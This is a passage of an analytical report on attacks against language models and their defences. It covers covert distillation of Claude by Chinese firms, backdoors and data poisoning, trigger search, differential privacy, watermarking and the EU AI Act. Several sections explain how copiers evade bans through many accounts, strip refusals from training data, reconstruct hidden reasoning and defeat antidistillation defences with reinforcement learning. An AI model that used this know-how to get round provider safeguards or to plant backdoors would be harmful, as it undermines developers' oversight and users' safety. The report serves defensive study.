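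The commerce ministry answered in more detail. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the ministry's view that the accusations have no legal basis and that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. The ministry also accused the US of double standards, because American firms have distilled Chinese models. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* reports that it had made the same point in July. The argument is fair about the technique itself, but the US complaint is largely about covert access, and American firms do not need fake accounts to learn from the many Chinese models that are free to download.

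It is much harder to establish how much copying contributed to Chinese models. The agencies call distillation the core of these firms' development strategy, and they consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the copiers collected, but gives no figures. Measuring the contribution directly would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the accused firms have everything needed to do that.

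Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that he also said Moonshot had bought restricted Nvidia servers and used more restricted chips in Thailand. If so, Moonshot had also invested heavily in computing power, and copied answers alone would not explain the result. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and some highlighted the model's technical innovations.

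Soon after its release, K3 sometimes called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an analysis showing that it did so in a significant share of answers. This is weaker evidence of deliberate copying than it seems, because a model can learn to do this from Claude conversations that people have posted online. If Moonshot was forwarding requests to Claude, as Anthropic later alleged, some of those answers could have come from Claude. Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights on 27 July, and anyone who ran them on their own computer could rule out forwarding.

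The accusers have a commercial interest in the outcome. K3 costs several times less to use than its American rivals, and CNA reported in July that the US was considering sanctions and a ban or limits on foreign open models. Anthropic, which has long supported limits on chip exports to China, presented its February findings as a further argument for those limits. Their commercial interest is a reason to want outside checks, especially because only the companies can see the full logs.

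The same companies trained their own models on other people's writing. The Decoder finds it ironic that Google and OpenAI complain about data theft. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic defended training on books without their authors' permission as fair use. It therefore needs another reason to object to others training on Claude's answers. It points to fraud, stolen payment details and breaches of its terms. Those are real differences in how the copiers got the text, but they do not settle whether training on a model's published answers is wrong in itself.

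### Bans, identity checks and hidden reasoning

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A provider could notice that volume by watching each account separately. The 16,000 requests that OpenAI counted came from more than 4,000 users over two days, or about four each, which looks like ordinary use. A provider has to compare prompts across accounts to detect that pattern.

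Anthropic has built software to do this and shares its findings with other companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as their subscription allows. Their other recommendations include subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers.

Bans alone have not stopped the copying. When Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic has since tightened identity checks and, according to Inc. Russia, now shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning by default. In its Fable 5.1 model, new accounts that connect through software can no longer change the text that precedes the reasoning. OpenAI made sign-up stricter and stopped people from replaying another user's encrypted reasoning. It also added a check to hold back output that might expose reasoning.

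### What a student inherits

A student learns to imitate the teacher on the kinds of prompts the copier chose. It can pick up useful methods, a writing style and some of the teacher's errors. If poisoning had taught the teacher a false claim about an election, a student trained on its answers about that election would probably learn the claim too. A backdoor with a rare trigger is less likely to pass to the student this way, because the copier's prompts would seldom contain the trigger.

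Whether the student learns to refuse requests depends on which of the teacher's responses the copier keeps. Suppose the copier's prompts include 100 requests for posts that smear a candidate, and the teacher refuses 90. If the copier trains the student on all 100 responses, 90 of them teach it to refuse. If the copier deletes the refusals as useless, the remaining ten all teach it to comply, though the student might still refuse because of its other training.

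A model trained to imitate another model's answers cannot learn safeguards that operate outside those answers, such as separate filters on messages or the closing of accounts that misuse the service. Anthropic wrote in February that illicit copies were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". The first wording is more defensible, because a copier could keep the original model's refusals or train its own.

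A copier can also use a model's outputs to train behaviour that the model itself does not have. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can acquire a trait from text that never mentions it, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student then named that animal more often as its favourite. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model weights.

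A toy model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows why. Its liking for cats is w₁, and its tendency to write a certain number is w₁ + w₂. Teacher and student both start at (0, 0), and someone changes the teacher to (1, 0), so both its tendencies are 1. Training the student to match only the number tendency moves its two weights equally, to (0.5, 0.5). The student's liking for cats rises to 0.5, although the training data contained only numbers. In a student with a different base model, the number tendency might depend on weights that have nothing to do with cats.

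*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's capacity depends on a setting called its rank. The researchers trained open models on 10,000 number lists and then asked them about their favourite animals. The effect was strongest at a middle rank, which varied by animal, and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

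The effect also depended on the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. With its default instructions in both training and testing, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When the researchers left the instructions out of the test, the same model mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers. The researchers' explanation may not cover the original results on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

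Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to pass Claude's traits to Qwen or Kimi, which have different base models. The risk is greater when two organisations fine-tune the same open model. If Millgate trained its chatbot on examples that a campaign group had generated with another copy of the same model, the chatbot might pick up traits that a search of the examples for political content would miss.

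### Whether copies will write propaganda

Copying would matter most for public information if it produced capable models without the original's reluctance to write propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested that reluctance but did not study copying. The researchers took harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources, excluded those that a fact-check had rated true, and asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting the rest. They counted a model as complying if it repeated the claim without weakening it or made it worse. As controls, they used 50 harmless political facts and 50 well-founded claims critical of China.

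The table shows how often seven of the models complied, and how often they warned that a state-backed claim was false or doubtful.

| Model | Developer named in the US advisory | Complied with state-backed claims | Warned about the claim | Complied with harmless facts | Complied with claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 13.2% | 80.8% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 25.3% | 74.4% | 88% | 24% |
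| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 44.5% | 62.5% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 61.7% | 27.1% | 96% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 63.8% | 11.2% | 98% | 90% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | Yes | 75.6% | 5.0% | 99% | 92% |
| Ministral 14B | No | 90.7% | 3.7% | 96% | 98% |

If DeepSeek and Z.ai trained these models on Claude's answers, little of Claude's tendency to refuse requests carried over. But the agencies say the accused firms copied several American models, including GPT and Gemini, which comply much more often than Claude does. The most compliant model comes from Mistral, a French company that the advisory does not mention, so a high compliance rate is not a sign of copying.

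Kimi K3 comes closest to Claude, and warned about false claims almost as often. It could have learned this from Claude's answers or from Moonshot's own training. Its low compliance rate also partly reflects political filtering. Its compliance was 64 percentage points lower for claims critical of China than for the harmless facts. Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the 200 requests about these claims, which can account for at most 27.5 points of the difference.

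Quelle and colleagues reached every model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies. Anthropic says many of the customer requests forwarded to Claude came from users of such services. Some answers credited to K3 or DeepSeek could therefore have been Claude's, although there is no evidence that this affected the benchmark.

The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports a test by the Institute of the Estonian Language of whether 60 models repeated Russian talking points when they answered questions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus ranked just behind Claude and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 at avoiding them. Qwen 3.6 belongs to a series that Anthropic says Alibaba trained on Claude's reasoning. The test did not measure whether models would write propaganda on request. A Claude model also graded the answers, and might have favoured those that resembled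 its own.

A direct test would use three copies of one base model. Researchers would train the first on a teacher model's answers, including its refusals, train the second on the same answers without the refusals, and leave the third unchanged for comparison. They would then give all three the same propaganda requests. Even a student model that refused them might not stay safe if its developer published the weights, because anyone could then fine-tune it to comply, and the teacher's owner could not stop them by closing an account.

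## Defences and what they cost

Operators can limit how much one training record can change a model, which makes poisoning and membership inference harder. They can also limit how much one answer reveals, which mainly hinders extraction but makes inference harder too. Both limits also restrict honest people, who supply most of the records and ask most of the questions.

### Tracking where records come from

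Millgate can remove a dishonest campaign's labels later if it records which account filed each report. Developers who train on other people's web pages rarely know who wrote each sentence, but they can trust some parts of a page less than others. Graf and colleagues suggest removing user comments before training or filtering them separately. They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive copies of a page to see which text is new.

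Nobody has measured how well these defences work, but Graf and colleagues' estimate allows a rough calculation. The extraction software kept 71.9% of planted comments. If a developer removed 19 of every 20 comment sections, that rate would fall to about 3.6%, and an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the dataset would have to try 3.8 million pages instead of 190,000. The developer would also lose the honest comments in the removed sections.

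Filters that look for poison in the text can add fairly little training time. *SCOUT* (2025) describes one for small text classifiers that trains a second, simpler model to help find triggers that fit naturally into a sentence. This added 19% to 32% to the training time. But such filters can fail even when the defender knows what to look for. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a bias in fine-tuning data that came entirely from the attacker, and the bias survived 11 defences of this kind.

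### Voting over separate slices of data

Another defence works without anyone having to identify the poisoned records. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) assign each training record to a slice of the data, using a fixed rule that depends only on that record. They train a separate model on each slice, and the models vote on every decision. A planted record enters only one slice, so it can change at most one vote.

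Suppose Millgate trains 1,001 filters this way, and 700 vote to show a comment while 301 vote to hide it. The lead is 399 votes, and each vote that changes sides reduces it by two. After 199 changes the result is 501 to 500, so no 199 planted records can get the comment hidden, whatever they contain. In general,

number of changes the decision can withstand = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

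with a small correction for ties. A comment that wins by only 510 to 491 can withstand just nine changes.

An edited record counts as two changes, because it leaves one slice and may enter another, so the 700-to-301 decision is safe against only 99 edited comments. If Millgate assigned comments to slices by their text alone, a false report would change a label without moving the comment, and the decision would be safe against 199 flipped labels. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger works only when the training data is poisoned.

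Splitting the training data into more slices means an attacker must change more votes, but it leaves each model with less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on datasets of 60,000 handwritten digits and 50,000 small photographs.

| Training data | Slices | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that half the decisions could withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
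| Digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs, attacker changes only labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

Digits are easy enough that a model trained on about 50 of them was right 77% of the time, and the vote corrected most of its errors. Photographs are harder, and with 250 slices the models were so poor that the vote became less accurate and less secure. The results in the last row are much better because every model could learn from all the pictures and only the labels were divided.

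A general defence far better than voting among models may not exist. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture holds, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data.

Applying the method to a large language model would take a great deal of computation, because the operator would have to run all the models to answer each question. Each model would also be much weaker, having been trained on only a thousandth of the pretraining data. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, avoided this weakness by dividing only the fine-tuning data. They made 500 copies of a language model with a billion parameters and fine-tuned each on 100 examples of choosing the right software tool for a request. The copies'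 vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. In at least half the test cases, an attacker would have needed to poison about 249 of the 50,000 examples, or 0.5%, to produce a specific wrong answer.

The time per answer on one graphics processor rose from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Running the copies in parallel would bring it back to 0.3 seconds but require far more hardware. The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies came from the same pretrained model, so poison in its pretraining data could affect every vote.

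Longer answers are harder to protect because one changed token can alter everything after it. In a test with 20 models, simple voting guaranteed that one poisoned example could not change the first six tokens of an answer, or about that many on average. With nine poisoned examples, the guarantee covered less than one token. In practice, voting gave more protection than it guaranteed. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning data to make models favour a chosen name or topic, the attack's success rate for "Trump" fell from 47.0% with a single model to 1.9% with voting.

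### Searching a finished model for a trigger

An organisation that downloads a model often can't inspect its training data. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test whether a defender could find the trigger without the training data or a clean copy for comparison. The defender had the weights and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Some models became hostile in response to a trigger, and others labelled harmful messages "safe", as a backdoored moderation filter might.

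The simplest method of finding the trigger worked best. It added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the model then misbehaved. Across 28 combinations of model and attack, the real trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. Methods that searched with gradients never found the real trigger, but they did find other strings that made the model misbehave.

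The 14 successes make the method look better than it is, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, whereas a defender would not know whether their list included it. Testing 24,000 single tokens takes 3.6 million prompts per model. The same tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, so testing every two-token trigger would take about 86 billion prompts. Ranking first can also mean very little when most tokens change the label, as 97% of the random tokens did in one message classifier.

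The attack most like propaganda made a model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he was the subject. It used no special token, so a defender who didn't already suspect that name would probably miss it. Some backdoors also shifted scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, by up to 10 points compared with a clean copy. Such a shift could be a useful warning sign, but a defender without a clean copy would not know what score to expect.

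Removing a suspected backdoor also makes a model less capable. *TARE* (2026) reports tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, using either further fine-tuning or pruning, which deletes part of the network. Each method removed the backdoor in seven of eight runs, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 11.5 points, averaged across the two methods. Only about 1.4 points of this drop came from removing the backdoor. The treatment did almost as much damage to a twin model that had never been poisoned, so an operator who treats a model on suspicion alone can expect nearly the same loss even if it has no backdoor.

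### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. Let S and S′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a training process that includes some randomness. In the definition that *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) uses, the process is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

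Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ

The smaller ε is, the closer the two probabilities must be. The other number, δ, is a small allowance for cases that exceed the limit.

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let O be all the models that would make an attacker's test answer "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of that answer is the test's true positive rate. If the record was not in the data, it is the false positive rate. Therefore

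true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

*That which we call private* (2019) gives a bound that holds for every possible test for a record, including tests nobody has invented. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes the same idea in statistical terms: any such test must either raise many false alarms or miss most of the real members.

With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack's true positive rate can't exceed 0.27% plus δ. For comparison, the likelihood-ratio attack found 1.4% of the members of a small GPT-2 model's training set at the same false positive rate. If 1% of the candidates were members, at most about 2.7% of those flagged would be members. The man who is 50% sure that a woman reported his threatening message could become at most 73% sure.

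The limit is looser for tests that raise more false alarms. With ε = 1, the true positive rate could in theory exceed the false positive rate by as much as 63 percentage points, though known attacks usually achieve a much smaller gap.

To train a model this way, developers usually calculate the gradient for each example separately and shorten any that exceed a fixed length, so that an unusual text can't change the weights much more than an ordinary one. They then add random noise to the combined gradient before updating the weights. Large batches help because the useful parts of many gradients add up while the noise stays the same size.

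Protection weakens quickly for groups of related records. The definition covers the removal of one record, so removing k records takes k applications. Each can multiply the probability by e^ε, which makes the factor for the group e^(kε), and the allowance δ grows as well. The table shows the resulting ceiling on the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, leaving out δ.

| Related records | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
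|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.74% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 40% |
| 5 | 15% | No limit |
| 7 | No limit | No limit |

"No limit" means that the formula gives a figure above 100%. A reader who left 50 comments on Millgate would therefore need much stronger protection than a reader who left one, or Millgate would have to count all of a reader's comments as a single record. Differential privacy is a weak defence against poisoning for the same reason. It limits the effect of one planted document, but for 250 documents the factor is e^250 even when ε is 1.

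### What private training costs

Google trained VaultGemma, an open model with a billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2, with a δ of about one in nine billion, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee is weaker for a whole article, because 5,000 tokens fill about five sequences and some documents appeared up to seven times in the data, with each copy counted separately. It would therefore give a long article no formal protection against an attack that tests whether the article was in the training data with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

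In practice, when Google prompted the model with 50-token openings from about a million training texts, the model continued none of them word for word, or nearly so. All the earlier Gemma models had reproduced some training text in this test.

The accuracy scores show the price.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, without privacy | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, released in 2019 |
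|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 is newer and was trained on different data. Google considers VaultGemma roughly as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier.

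The loss on general knowledge matters most for a news chatbot. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims with software. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, although its training data probably included the articles and GPT-2's could not have. Private training left gaps in the model's knowledge, and the model filled them with false statements.

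Millgate would be more likely to use differential privacy when it fine-tunes a model on its archive. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned an older model on articles about recent AI products. Without differential privacy, the share of correct claims rose from 32.9% to 37.7%. With ε = 16 it reached 33.8%, and with ε = 8 it was 31.6%, no better than before training. At ε = 16 the factor e^ε is almost nine million, so the formal limit is useless at any realistic false positive rate. The noise might still hinder real attacks, but Millgate would lose most of the benefit of fine-tuning and gain no meaningful guarantee.

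The researchers also counted how often a small model had to see an invented fact to learn it. Without differential privacy, one appearance in each of 15 passes through the data was enough. With an ε of 13 or less, the model did not learn the fact even from 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in all. These thresholds depend heavily on the size of the dataset, since VaultGemma learned some facts with an ε of 2. But differential privacy, by definition, limits the influence of rare facts as well as rare secrets.

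### Hidden scores, rate limits and linked accounts

An operator can make a model harder to copy by revealing less in each answer. Hiding exact scores greatly slows attacks that solve equations to recover the model's parameters, but it barely affects attackers who train an imitation on its answers.

Adding noise to scores is a compromise between showing and hiding them. *ScoreShield* (2026) tests this on the similarity scores that a retrieval system uses to choose documents. With exact scores, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model answered 55% of questions correctly, compared with a baseline of about 46%. With enough noise for ε = 1, accuracy fell to 39%, below the baseline. At ε = 100, accuracy could return to 55%, but the limit of e^100, a 44-digit number, was too large to rule anything out.

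Rate limits slow a copier who has only one account. At 100 queries a day, the 67,349 queries that Krishna and colleagues used to copy a sentiment classifier would take almost two years. With 100 accounts, they would take about a week. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) points out that copiers are limited by their supply of good prompts as well as by the number of queries, because good prompts are expensive to produce. A copier who is short of prompts can ask the same one several times and keep the best answer. Rate limits therefore hinder a copier with many accounts and few prompts less than one would expect from the daily quota.

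Providers look for groups of linked accounts to catch people copying their models, though Alibaba's operators soon replaced the accounts that Anthropic banned. When copiers are rare, many of the flagged accounts are likely to belong to honest users. Suppose 5,000 of a service's million accounts belong to copiers, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag 4,500 copiers and 9,950 honest users. Banning every flagged account immediately would hurt more than twice as many honest users as copiers, so the provider would need a second check, such as a request for identification, which some journalists and dissidents can't safely provide.

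### Marking a copy

A watermark helps a provider recognise a copy of its model after someone has made it. In one common design, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each token, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one half. Readers don't notice, but a copy trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference.

The provider can test a suspected copy by counting how many of its output tokens come from the favoured halves. In n tokens of unmarked text, about n/2 should, with a standard deviation of √n/2. If 5,200 of 10,000 tokens do, the excess over the expected 5,000 is four standard deviations of 50 tokens each, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. In a sample of 500 tokens, the same 52% would be less than one standard deviation above the expected number, which is too small an excess to show copying.

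Watermarks don't prevent copying, and a copier can weaken them by having another model paraphrase the answers before training on them. Detecting the watermark in a suspect model also doesn't prove that anyone used fake accounts, because the model could have picked it up from chatbot answers that people posted online.

### Spoiling the answers for a student

Some providers try to make answers useful to people but bad for training other models. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a method that does this by changing how a model chooses each token. The method weighs how likely the token is in a normal answer against how much it would harm a student model trained on the text, which it estimates with a small stand-in for the student. Providers can adjust the balance, but increasing the harm to the student also makes answers worse for everyone.

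In the range that Libon and colleagues consider usable, the method reduced the student model's accuracy on school mathematics by about 40% and the original model's by 20%. Few customers would accept a 20% loss. The method also left repetitive passages in the original model's answers. When Libon and colleagues deleted these passages before training the student, which required no extra queries, its accuracy rose significantly.

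Another approach rewrites the reasoning after the model has finished. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), this cut one student model's accuracy on the same kind of problems from 74.9% to 13.6%. A copier who discarded the reasoning and trained only on the final answers did even worse, with an accuracy of 6.1%.

These tests measured the student immediately after it learned from the answers. A serious copier would probably continue with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training favours the attempts that reach the right answer. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) added this step to a test of antidistillation sampling. Two settings of the defence, which reduced the original model's accuracy by 10% and 30%, clearly weakened the student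 at first. After reinforcement learning, it did almost as well as a student trained on unaltered answers. Only a setting that reduced the original model's accuracy by 86% had a lasting effect. The student was tiny, with half a billion parameters, but larger companies have more computing power for this extra training.

Hiding a model's reasoning also gives limited protection against copying. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained a model to write plausible reasoning from only a question, an answer and, in some tests, a short summary. Student models learned more from this invented reasoning than from the answers and summaries. Javaheri and colleagues found that even an untrained, weaker model could fill in the steps well enough. After reinforcement learning, their student improved about as much as one that had seen the full reasoning.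 They conclude that a provider can protect its reasoning only by leaving so much out of its answers that they become less useful to honest users. For example, a researcher who asks for a mathematical proof needs all the steps that would help someone copy the model.

### Who loses when defences get stricter

Open data helps outsiders find flaws. Graf and colleagues, for example, relied on the Allen Institute for AI's published filtering software. But attackers can use the same software to check whether their text would get through. If a platform published its moderation filter's training data and code, attackers could also train a close copy without querying the filter. Releasing data only to approved researchers would reduce this risk, but the platform would then decide who could examine it.

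Strict query limits favour attackers over auditors. At 100 queries a day, an auditor who obeys the rules needs 100 days to test 10,000 comments, while an attacker with 100 fake accounts needs one day. Hiding a model's scores makes audits less informative, and altering its answers to hinder copying can make it look less accurate than it is. Giving auditors who identify themselves a separate, higher quota and exact scores could avoid these problems.

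Defences applied to training data most clearly harm people who write differently from the majority. Suppose 2% of Millgate's honest comments are in a local dialect, and a new quality filter rejects 40% of these but only 5% of the rest. The dialect's share of the training data falls to about 1.3%, and the moderation filter learns less about how the dialect's speakers use words.

Voting can silence a small group even if no filter rejects its comments. Suppose a community uses an old insult as a friendly greeting in 300 comments, while everyone else uses it with hostility. Those comments can reach at most 300 of Millgate's 1,001 models. The other 701 were trained only on the hostile use and would probably vote to hide the greeting. The voting rule overrides these honest comments just as it would override 300 planted ones. Differential privacy has a similar effect on rare facts. Millgate could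 reduce the harm by sending comments with a divided vote to a human moderator who knows the community.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and "confidentiality attacks". The Act's introductory text mentions membership inference as an example of an attack on trained models. The Act doesn't specify a method, such as differential privacy, or the number of poisoned records a system must withstand.

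Most systems that moderate, rank or write public information fall outside this duty. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit and policing, but not content moderation, recommendation, crowd fact-checking or news chatbots as such. It does include systems intended to influence election outcomes or how people vote. A campaign's persuasion chatbot could count as high-risk, while Millgate's chatbot probably wouldn't, even if poisoning made it repeat lies about a candidate.

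The duty also doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including elections, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.

Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the equipment it runs on. The duty clearly covers theft of the weights. It is less clear how far it covers poisoned web pages or copying through ordinary queries, because neither is mentioned in the article.

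Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, is more directly relevant to large social networks. It requires the largest platforms to assess how deliberate manipulation, including the use of fake accounts, adds to risks such as harm to elections. They must also give approved researchers access to certain data, which could help auditors who can't learn enough from queries. In the United States, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes defences and their limits, but following it is voluntary.

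Regulators will have to decide what counts as adequate protection. Libon and colleagues warn that a company could cite a defence as proof of compliance after testing it only against a weak attacker. Antidistillation sampling, for example, would pass a test in which the copier stops after one round of training, but fail if the copier kept training.
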